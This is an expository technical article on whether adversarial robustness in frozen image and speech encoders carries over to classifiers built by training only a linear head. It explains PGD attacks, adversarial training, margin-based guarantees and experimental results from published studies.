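# Frozen robust encoders with linear heads: does robustness carry over to downstream classification?

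## What does it mean for robustness to carry over?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has two parts. The encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns an input such as a photograph into a vector of numbers, its features. The linear head is a single layer at the end. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the whole as

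$$f(x) = W\,g(x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $g$ is the encoder and $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights for each class. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to lower a loss, a number that is large when the scores on labelled examples are badly wrong.

Good encoders take a great deal of data and computing to train, and their features are often useful for unforeseen tasks. Developers therefore take an existing encoder, freeze it (leave its weights unchanged) and train only a new linear head on the task they care about, the downstream task. This is called linear probing. The main alternative, fine-tuning, also trains some or all of the encoder's weights. Linear probing is common practice. *Dithering Defense* (2026), a study of attacks on vision models, fits linear heads to DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, wherever no ready-made head exists. Speech researchers do much the same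 with audio encoders.

A robust encoder is trained so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input barely alter the features it produces. If we add a new linear head to such an encoder, does the resulting classifier also resist these changes on a task the encoder's makers never considered?

### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An input is adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong even though it lies within a distance ε of an input that the classifier gets right. ε is called the radius, and the norm is the way of measuring the distance. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel separately, so a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel shift by at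 most 8 of its 255 steps of brightness. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

The attacker's problem is to find the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss ℓ the most, given the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the weights, so they can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a step guided by this gradient and, if the step goes outside the allowed radius, moves back to the nearest point within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several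 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

That was somewhat optimistic as a guide to testing, since Croce and Hein showed that PGD can fail badly. This is partly because its step size is fixed and partly because the gradient of the usual loss can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident. On one model, dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made a failing attack succeed. This fault is called gradient masking: adversarial perturbations exist, but following the gradients does not find them. Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of other types, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified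 correctly under attack) was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. Any such figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where these failed, and it means little without the norm and the radius. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs is called clean accuracy.

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training of the network. Where θ stands for all the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled examples, the aim is

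$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

PGD perturbs each batch of examples against the current network, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed batch. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) still describe this method as the standard for measuring new defences, because it has consistently withstood attacks designed to defeat it. One way to get a robust encoder is to train a classifier this way and discard its head. Another is to train the encoder without labels and directly penalise how far perturbations move its features.

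### Three claims under one word

"Robustness transfers" can mean that a classifier built by freezing a robust encoder and fitting a linear head to clean examples of a new task keeps its accuracy under attack. Whether and how far this happens is the main question here, and the answer depends on what the classifier's robust accuracy is compared with. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, give both of the comparisons that matter. One of their tasks was spoken keyword recognition, with the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation limited to about 3 per cent of the recording's.

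| Keyword recognition with Wav2Vec2 Large | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frozen encoder, head trained on clean speech | 95.2% | 5.5% |
| Robust frozen encoder, head trained on clean speech | 93.7% | 62.2% |
| Whole network adversarially trained on the task | 91.0% | 82.9% |

The classifier was much more robust with the robust encoder than with the ordinary one, but it fell about twenty points short of a classifier adversarially trained on the task itself. A paper that reports only the first comparison makes it look as if robustness carries over nearly completely.

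A weaker version of this claim is that the ranking of encoders by robustness carries over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares how much accuracy encoders lose under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with how much they lose after linear probing on other tasks. For one type of attack, the rank correlation between these losses was 0.93. A stable ranking helps someone choose an encoder, but it can hold even when every encoder is fragile. MoCoV3, which had comparatively small losses, still lost more than half of its accuracy to another type of attack, both on ImageNet and on the new tasks.

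The second claim concerns clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) fitted linear heads to frozen ImageNet encoders for 12 image tasks. On every task, the best robust encoder had higher average accuracy than the ordinary one. The gap was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (95.5 against 81.3 per cent), and negligible on a set of textures (70.4 against 70.3). They picked the training radius separately for each task, and the best choice varied widely, so the result does not mean that any robust encoder will beat any ordinary one. Their explanation is that adversarial training constrains which features a network learns and happens to favour more widely useful ones. That may well be right, but it does not settle how the new classifier performs under attack.

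A third claim is that a certificate carries over to the downstream classifier. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction for a given input. A failed attack does not prove this, since a harmful perturbation may exist that the attack did not find. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that, under stated conditions, a guarantee for an encoder of graphs (networks of nodes and links) against changes in at most $k$ places also holds for the downstream classifier. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) uses "transfer" in another sense, passing certified robustness from a teacher network to a student by training the student to match the teacher's outputs, without a frozen encoder.

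In research on attacks, "transfer" usually has a different meaning. An attacker crafts an adversarial input against one model, and the same input fools another model whose weights the attacker has never seen. Robust models can make this easier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that inputs crafted against adversarially trained models fooled other models more often than inputs crafted against ordinary models did, especially when the target was also adversarially trained.

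### Why reuse is attractive

Researchers want the first claim to be true mostly because adversarial training takes so much compute. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with K steps takes roughly K times as much compute as ordinary training, as Johnson and Rim point out. With ten steps, each weight update takes eleven of these passes instead of one. Researchers have tried using a single step, but this often fails. Within a few rounds of training, robust accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training climbs, sometimes above clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this collapse, but a developer would still have to run it again for each new task.

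Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.7 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, then a record, from a network trained on 500 million samples. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Few people with a downstream task have that much data, and many have only a handful of examples per class.

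Linear probing avoids most of the computation that adversarial training requires. ResNet-50, a typical image encoder, produces 2,048 features, so a head for 100 classes has about 205,000 weights to train, compared with more than 20 million in the encoder. Training the head also requires no adversarial examples. Some users have no practical alternative. PaliGemma, a system that answers questions about pictures, feeds the output of a frozen image encoder into a language model, and *Dithering Defense* notes that adversarially training that encoder would mean retraining the entire system. The initial adversarial training still takes a lot of computation, so it is worthwhile only if many tasks share the resulting encoder.

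### From robust features to robust foundation models

The idea of dealing with the features first goes back at least to 2018, when defences were faring badly. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, mention that one group had reported breaking six defences submitted to a conference before it took place. They proposed the easier problem of finding robust features, which are functions of the input that change little under perturbation but still differ from one data point to another. The second condition excludes constant functions, which are perfectly stable but useless. Given such features, they wrote, one can hope for a robust model if the classifier on top is "reasonably Lipschitz", meaning that a small change in the features can cause only a proportionately small change in the scores. A linear head with weights of moderate size fits this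 description. They also expected that finding robust features first would be less demanding than training a robust model directly.

Garg and colleagues built a graph joining data points that lie close together, then took their own features from eigenvectors of a matrix describing that graph, which give similar values to neighbouring points. They tested 20 such features with a linear classifier on handwritten digits. For large enough perturbations, one version beat an adversarially trained network. But the comparison favoured the linear classifier, because both were tested on images crafted to fool the network. Garg and colleagues reused those images because gradients through their own features took too much computation. They called the experiments a proof of concept and warned that stronger attacks might lower the figures. They also used the same dataset for the features and the classifier,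 so they did not test the features on a new task.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested whether robustness transfers in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, which they believed to be the first in-depth study of the question. They first examined where in a network the robustness resides. They divided an adversarially trained network into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on clean images from the same task. Robust accuracy held and even rose slightly when they retrained only the final blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they extended the retraining to earlier blocks. This suggested that the encoder was the source of robustness. They then froze robust encoders, trained new heads on other datasets using only clean images, and found that part of the robustness survived. Nern and colleagues later proved why it should, based on the margin by which the head separates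 the classes.

Researchers have since turned to large encoders that many systems share. CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text, is built into image generators and models that converse about pictures. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained a robust text encoder to go with the existing robust CLIP image encoders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims for one adversarially tuned encoder that stays robust across diverse tasks without retraining for each.

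*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses the term "robust foundation models" for a plan in which a large organisation pays for adversarial training once and recovers the money by licensing the model, which everyone else adapts cheaply. Kumano proves that something like this is possible in a simplified setting. A linear transformer (a stripped-down form of the architecture behind language models), adversarially trained on many tasks from one mathematical family, approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on unseen tasks from that family. Ordinary training generally does not reach that error, even with unlimited data. The theorem does not settle the case of linear probing, because the model adapts using labelled examples in its input, with no new head. In small experiments on pairs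 of classes from the Caltech-256 image collection, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent. Kumano writes that it is still unknown whether the plan is useful at the scale of today's foundation models.

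## Why should a linear head inherit the encoder's stability?

Suppose that no allowed perturbation moved an encoder's features at all, so that $g(x+\delta) = g(x)$ for every $\delta$ within the radius. The features are the head's only input, so no attack could change the prediction. This would be true of any head, linear or not, however badly trained. In practice, perturbations move even a robust encoder's features a little, and with some heads a small movement is enough to change the prediction. Nern and colleagues worked out how far the features can move without changing a linear head's prediction.

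### How far the features can move

Write $\Delta g = g(x+\delta) - g(x)$ for the change in the features. Its length, $\|\Delta g\|_2$, is the feature displacement. Let $w_j$ be the row of weights for class $j$, and let $y$ be the class with the highest score on the clean input. To change the prediction, an attacker must bring some rival class $j$ level with $y$. After the perturbation, the gap between the two scores is

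$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot g(x+\delta) = (w_y-w_j)\cdot g(x) + (w_y-w_j)\cdot\Delta g.$$

The first term on the right is the old gap, which is positive, and the second is the entire effect of the attack. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. The attack can therefore reduce the gap by at most $\|w_y-w_j\|_2\,\|\Delta g\|_2$. The gap stays positive if the old gap is larger than this. Dividing by the length of the weight difference, and requiring the same for every rival, gives

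$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;<\; \frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot g(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}\qquad\text{for every rival class } j.$$

The fraction on the right is the normalised margin between $y$ and $j$. If the largest possible displacement within the radius is below the smallest normalised margin, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. This is Theorem 2 of Nern and colleagues. Many heads also add a constant to each class's score, in which case the old gap includes these constants and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

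The derivation assumes nothing about how the encoder was trained or what the new task is. It also doesn't use the correct label, since $y$ is the predicted class. A wrong prediction can be as stable as a right one, so the theorem guarantees robust accuracy only on inputs that the head already classifies correctly.

The condition has a geometric interpretation. A linear head divides feature space with flat boundaries, and the normalised margin is the distance from $g(x)$ to the boundary between two classes. Mousavi and colleagues point out that the region where the head predicts class $y$ is an intersection of half-spaces, so the smallest normalised margin is exactly the distance to the edge of that region. *DeepFool* (2015) uses the same geometry to design an attack, since the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's prediction moves the input to the nearest face of the polyhedron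 around it. A more careful analysis of the head could not improve the condition, because some displacement only slightly longer than the margin does change the prediction. The condition can be stricter than necessary only because the encoder may be unable to produce that displacement.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) had already proved a similar guarantee for whole networks in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They divided the score gap by its steepest slope near the input, and noted that this bound is exact for linear classifiers. The steepest slope is very hard to compute for a deep network. Analyzing the encoder and the linear head separately confines this difficulty to the encoder, because the head's slope is easy to compute.

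### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces two features, with values (3, 1) for some image, and the head has three classes, with weights A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). The scores are 3, 1 and −3, so the prediction is A. The gap between the scores for A and B is 2, and the difference of their weights, (1, −1), has length √2, so the normalised margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Between A and C the gap is 6 and the length is 2, so the margin is 3. Since the smaller margin is 1.41, no change to the features shorter than 1.41 in length can change the prediction.

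A longer displacement may or may not change it.

| Displacement | New features | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −3 | A |
| Length 1.6 along (−1, 1) | (1.87, 2.13) | 1.87 | 2.13 | −1.87 | B |
| Length 1.6 along (0, 1) | (3, 2.6) | 3 | 2.6 | −3 | A |

The direction (−1, 1) is perpendicular to the boundary with B. Features moving along (0, 1) would meet that boundary at an angle, and would have to move by 2 to reach it.

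Now suppose that allowed perturbations move this encoder's features by at most 1, so the prediction A is safe. The encoder is then reused for a task with two classes it barely distinguishes: D, with features (3, 0.1), and E, with features (3, −0.1). A head with weights (0, 1) for D and (0, −1) for E classifies both correctly, but the normalised margin is only 0.2/2 = 0.1, a tenth of the possible displacement. No linear head can give both classes a larger margin, because any straight boundary between two points 0.2 apart passes within 0.1 of at least one of them. Multiplying the weights by 100 changes the scores for D's features from 0.1 and −0.1 to 10 and −10, but it also multiplies the length of the weight difference by 100, so the margin is still 0.1. The condition therefore guarantees nothing on this task, even though the encoder is as stable as it was on the first.

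### How much the loss can rise

Theorem 2 concerns one input at a time. Nern and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the average loss over all the inputs that a task might present. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be that average on clean inputs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the average when an attacker perturbs each input to do the most damage. For a sample of $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

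$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\ \le\ L(W)\,C_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2\ +\ C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

The average in the middle is the adversarial sensitivity score, which is the largest displacement possible within the radius for each input, averaged over the sample. It depends only on the encoder and the inputs, so anyone can estimate it without labels and before choosing a head. $L(W)$ measures the size of the head. For the usual classification loss, it is the length of the longest row of weights, because no score can change by more than that length times the displacement.

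$C_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A function is $C$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $C$ times the change in its input. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The logarithm alone is not Lipschitz, because it becomes infinitely steep as the probability approaches zero. As a function of the scores, though, the loss is

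$$\ell(f,y) = -f_y+\log\sum_i e^{f_i}.$$

If no score changes by more than $t$, the first term changes by at most $t$. Each exponential changes by a factor of at most $e^t$, so the logarithm of their sum also changes by at most $t$. The total change is at most $2t$, so $C_1$ is 2. Nern and colleagues reach the same constant using Jensen's inequality. The theorem also covers other common losses, including some for predicting quantities instead of classes.

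In the worked example, the longest row of weights has length 1, so moving the features by 1 can raise the loss on class A by at most 2. Moving them that far straight towards B raises it from 0.13 to 0.45. The bound can be just as loose in practice. Nern and colleagues took an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and fitted a head for CIFAR-10. From measurements of the head and the encoder, they calculated a limit of about 8.6, while the loss under attack rose by 0.74.

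The last term in the theorem covers the risk that the sample is unrepresentative. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Here the quantities are the rises in loss on individual inputs, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the term is about 0.014 times $C_2$. The inequality requires the classifier to be fixed before the sample is drawn. If a developer fits the head to the same examples, its weights depend on all of them, so the losses are no longer independent and tend to be lower than on new data. The sample should therefore contain only inputs that were not used to train the head.

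This restriction comes from the order of steps in the proof. One could instead apply Hoeffding's inequality to the displacements, which depend only on the frozen encoder. The head's training inputs could then be used, provided the encoder was not trained on them, but the last term would contain the largest possible displacement instead of $C_2$. Nern and colleagues also give a version without a sampling term, which holds for any given dataset but does not cover inputs outside it.

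Theorem 1 gives a reason to penalise large weights when training the head. With such a penalty, the longest row in the CIFAR-10 head shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. However, a smaller rise in loss does not necessarily mean more robust predictions, because halving every weight halves the theorem's limit without changing any prediction on clean or perturbed inputs. The normalised margin is the better guide here, since dividing by the length of the weight difference cancels the rescaling.

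### What displacement alone cannot settle

The condition in Theorem 2 is sufficient for a stable prediction, but not necessary. On the CIFAR-10 task, 42.2 per cent of test images stayed correctly classified under attack, while only 13.4 per cent met the condition. Some of the difference may arise because Nern and colleagues used PGD, which can miss harmful perturbations. Much of it, though, is probably because the theorem assumes that the attacker can aim the largest displacement straight at the nearest boundary. Mousavi and colleagues have evidence that this is often impossible. When they attacked their finished speech system on a task of recognising what a spoken command asks for, the perturbations that moved the features furthest were often not the most harmful. An attack that pushed the features as far as possible left 84.6 per cent of the commands correctly classified, while one that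 aimed to reduce the normalised margin left 68.3 per cent.

Another problem is that the encoder's adversarial sensitivity score depends on the scale of its features. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying every weight in the head by ten leaves the classifier unchanged, but reduces the sensitivity score to a tenth of its value. Both theorems still hold, because the normalised margin also falls to a tenth and the larger weights cancel the smaller score in the bound on the loss. But we can't tell from the sensitivity score alone which of two encoders is more robust unless their features are on a common scale. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem in its definitions by rescaling every feature to have mean zero and variance one.

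Even the comparison between displacement and margin can depend on the units of individual features. If perturbations to the earlier image with features (3, 1) can move only the second feature, by at most 1.6, the prediction is safe. The condition fails to show this because 1.6 exceeds the normalised margin of 1.41. Halving the second feature and doubling its weight again leaves the classifier unchanged, but the largest displacement becomes 0.8 and the normalised margin 2/√5, or about 0.89, so the condition holds. A classifier may therefore fail the test because of the chosen coordinates, even when its prediction is safe.

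The most serious problem is that an encoder can become stable by discarding the differences between inputs. A constant encoder, the extreme case, has a sensitivity score of zero. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), which trains networks to keep their score gaps large relative to their Lipschitz constant, describes the method as a compromise between an expressive but very uneven function and a constant one. Mousavi and colleagues penalise both displacement and any drift of the clean features away from those of the original encoder. With both penalties, displacement fell by 81.8 per cent compared with the ordinary encoder. Without the second penalty, it fell by 93.2 per cent, but clean accuracy was 18.7 points lower than with both penalties and robust accuracy was 30.3 points lower, because the encoder had lost much of the information the heads needed to tell classes apart.

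For a linear encoder, one can state both requirements exactly. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) study encoders that project the input onto a lower-dimensional subspace. For every input, the largest displacement is the radius times a constant that depends only on the subspace. They look for a subspace that keeps this constant small while losing little of the data. For CIFAR-10 images, they wrote each colour channel as 1,024 coefficients of wave patterns. A perturbation of up to ε in every coefficient can have a Euclidean length of 32ε. They found 200-dimensional subspaces that retained more than 99 per cent of the signal and limited the displacement to about 20ε. Such a subspace may still fail to separate the classes of a particular task, because the classes may differ in the small part that the projection removes.

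### Two meanings of "robust feature"

Garg and colleagues state exactly how stable and how varied a robust feature must be. Take a dataset $X$ of $n$ points, and let $F(X)$ be the list of values that a feature assigns to them. The feature is robust to perturbations of size ε, up to a tolerance η, if

$$\|F(X)-F(X')\|_2\le\eta$$

for every dataset $X'$ that results from moving each point by at most ε. In addition, the squared deviations of the values from their mean must add up to 1. This excludes constants and also fixes the scale, so nobody can meet the definition just by shrinking the feature.

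The features come from a graph that joins any two points closer than some threshold. The first eigenvector used gives each point $i$ a value $v_i$, keeping the values of joined points as close as possible by minimising the sum of $(v_i-v_j)^2$ over all joined pairs, with the mean fixed at 0 and the sum of squares at 1.

They illustrate this with two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and the threshold is 6ε. The graph therefore has two separate pieces, and if the clusters are the same size, the feature is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on one and $-1/\sqrt{n}$ on the other. If an attacker moves every point by up to ε, any distance changes by at most 2ε, so points in the same cluster are still within 6ε and points in different clusters are still at least 8ε apart. The graph keeps the same two pieces, so the feature does not change.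 In another artificial case, with data on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, they prove that their features send almost all of the inner sphere to one point and almost all of the outer sphere to another, even under perturbation, so practically any head suffices.

In other cases the features do change, which is why Garg and colleagues want a "reasonably Lipschitz" classifier on top. A head with a Lipschitz constant of 100 can turn a change of 0.01 in the features into a change of 1 in a score. Small weights alone are not enough, as classes D and E show, because they narrow the gap between the scores as much as they reduce the scores' sensitivity. The features must also separate the classes enough for a head with moderate weights to give clearly different scores.

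The definition cannot ensure this, because it makes no use of labels. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that their features carry any information about the classes. A feature that tracks the overall brightness of a photograph might vary widely and resist small perturbations, yet be of no help in telling cats from dogs. Ilyas and colleagues use the same term for something that does depend on the task. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they call a feature $f$ robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

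$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

Features that are robust in this sense on one task may be useless on another. A reusable encoder needs features that are varied enough for some to be robust in this sense on a future task that is not yet known, and that are also stable in Garg and colleagues' sense.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also supports inheritance. Ordinary training uses any feature that improves clean accuracy, robust or not, so they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until a robust network gave it nearly the same features as the original. A new network trained normally on the altered images had good accuracy on the original test set, both clean and under attack. When they used an ordinary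 network's features to make the images instead, the new network had almost no robustness. A frozen robust encoder similarly limits the head to the features it supplies. The comparison is not exact, because their new network learned all its own weights and the task stayed the same.

### Robustness learned from examples in the input

Kumano's 2026 theorem on adversarially trained linear transformers has a stronger conclusion than either theorem about linear heads, but it concerns in-context learning. In that setting, a model adapts without a new head or weight changes. Its input contains $N$ clean labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query, which the attacker may perturb.

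Each task consists of two classes, which form mirror-image Gaussian clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. Every task uses the same pair of clouds in a new random orientation, so the model has to infer the orientation from the examples. If μ is the centre of one cloud before rotation, Σ the matrix describing its spread and $U$ the rotation, the classifier with the lowest robust error is linear, with weights

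$$w=U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the radius. Adding τ penalises long weight vectors. This helps because, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation Δ changes the score by at most $\|w\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2$, so shorter weight vectors limit how much an attacker can change the score.

Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, adversarially trained on $T$ such tasks, comes close to this classifier on new ones. Its robust error exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}+1/N$, so coming close requires both many training tasks and many examples in the input. Ordinary training generally falls short because it leads the model towards the weights with τ = 0. It does equally well when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, for example when the clouds are perfectly round, because adding τ then changes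 the length of $w$ but not its direction.

An earlier theorem in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) covered only single-layer models and features of two fixed strengths. It also bounded the average margin under attack, which can be positive even when the model misclassifies many individual inputs. The paper does clearly explain why adapting to each task matters. In its simplest tasks, one feature matches the label exactly and the rest are only weakly related to it, but the reliable feature differs from task to task. A linear classifier adversarially trained on one task relies only on that task's reliable feature, so it is vulnerable on all the other tasks. The transformer can use each task's examples to find its reliable feature.

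The pretraining also differs from that of a robust encoder. For Kumano's model, adversarial training covers the whole procedure. The model receives clean examples and then an attacked query, and training lowers the loss on that query. A robust encoder's pretraining covers only the features. A downstream user later fits the head to clean data, usually with a loss that doesn't directly account for normalised margins.

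In-context adaptation also has drawbacks. Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The number of examples needed to come within a fixed distance of the best achievable error grows with the square root of the input's dimension for robust prediction, while ordinary prediction needs only one example. In an experiment on pairs of classes from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 per cent.

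## How much robustness survives when only the head is retrained?

A linear head inherits robustness wherever its normalised margins exceed the encoder's feature displacement, but only experiments can show how often that happens on real tasks. Shafahi and colleagues ran the basic experiment in 2019, training every head on clean images only, so any robustness in the classifier had to come from the encoder.

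### Resetting a network from the last layer backwards

Their test, which reset and retrained a network's last blocks, pointed to the encoder as the source of robustness. It used two Wide ResNets (a common type of image classifier) adversarially trained at a radius of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.25 per cent and a robust accuracy of 45.84 per cent against 20 steps of PGD. The CIFAR-100 network reached 59.87 and 22.76 per cent. Ordinary networks had higher clean accuracy, 95.01 and 78.84 per cent, but no robust accuracy.

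The reset blocks were retrained for 20,000 steps on clean images from the same dataset. Resetting only the last block amounts to linear probing on the network's own task. Robust accuracy survived in that case and collapsed only when earlier blocks were also reset and retrained.

So the head needs no adversarial training, at least when the encoder has already been trained on the task. Keeping the robust weights in the early blocks did not prevent the collapse. Presumably those blocks let through some of the small differences that attacks exploit, and later blocks trained on clean images learn to rely on them. A linear head on the encoder's final features has much less capacity to do so. But this test is the most favourable one possible for a linear head, since adversarial training had shaped the features to separate exactly these classes.

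### Moving the encoder to a new dataset

In the transfer experiments, Shafahi and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and trained a new one on a different dataset. Some encoders came from CIFAR networks, and others from two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one of them adversarially. For the ImageNet encoders, they used a perturbation radius of 5/255 because robust ImageNet models could not withstand perturbations as large as those used on CIFAR. The robust ImageNet classifier had 59.05 per cent clean accuracy and about 27 per cent robust accuracy. They enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels a side to fit the ImageNet model's input size.

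Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Transfer | Radius | Ordinary frozen encoder | Robust frozen encoder | Adversarial training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% / 0.00% | 72.05% / 17.70% | 87.25% / 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% / 0.00% | 41.59% / 11.63% | 59.87% / 22.76% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% / 0.01% | 88.33% / 22.66% | 82.00% / 53.11% |
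| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% / 0.05% | 68.88% / 15.21% | 59.90% / 29.54% |

The ordinary encoder is the baseline. Its robust accuracy is practically zero in every row, so neither the new task nor the simplicity of a linear head protects the classifier. Any robust accuracy with the frozen robust encoder therefore comes from adversarial training on a different dataset, and in that sense robustness transfers.

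The frozen robust encoders reached between 39 and 51 per cent of the robust accuracy of a network of the same type adversarially trained on the target task. On CIFAR-10 the shortfall was 28 percentage points with the CIFAR-100 encoder and 30 with the ImageNet encoder. The record CIFAR-10 network of 2024 did much better than these adversarially trained baselines, even though it was tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The frozen encoders therefore lack most of the attainable robustness, at least on CIFAR-10.

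Shafahi and colleagues also point out that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of the 27 per cent accuracy under attack of the ImageNet classifier that supplied its encoder. This comparison overstates how much robustness carries over, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and is a much easier task than ImageNet, which has a thousand. It is fairer to count only the images that each classifier gets right without an attack. The ImageNet classifier still got about 46 per cent of those right under attack, while the CIFAR-10 classifier got only 26 per cent. The network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 got 65 per cent.

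Shafahi and colleagues repeated their 20-step PGD tests with the CW attack, which works on the gaps between class scores and so keeps a useful gradient when the classifier is very confident. Robust accuracy under CW was at most two points lower than under PGD with the CIFAR encoders, and about three points higher with the ImageNet encoder. This makes severe gradient masking unlikely, though AutoAttack would probably have lowered robust accuracy somewhat.

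### New classes and few images

Moving between datasets changes both the classes and the image style. To separate these effects, Shafahi and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-100's classes into two sets of 50, adversarially trained an encoder on one set, and then trained a head on clean images for each set.

| Head trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's own 50 classes | 64.96% | 25.16% |
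| The other 50 classes | 58.48% | 15.86% |

Although the images come from the same collection, changing only the classes reduced robust accuracy by more than a third. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this drop. Among images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack also fell, from 39 to 27 per cent.

Only the second row measures transfer, because the encoder was adversarially trained on the classes in the first. Shafahi and colleagues instead average the two rows, get 61.72 per cent clean and 20.51 per cent robust accuracy, and conclude that the result matches adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100 (59.87 and 22.76 per cent). But each head had to choose among only 50 classes, whereas the network they compare it with had to choose among 100.

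Their experiment with small training sets supports freezing more strongly. They varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class and compared three ways of training a robust classifier: adversarial training from scratch, adversarial fine-tuning of the robust ImageNet network, and a clean head on the frozen robust ImageNet encoder. With very few images per class, the frozen encoder had the best clean and robust accuracy. As the number of images grew, adversarial fine-tuning overtook the frozen encoder in robust accuracy, but the frozen encoder kept its lead in clean accuracy and used about a third of the compute.

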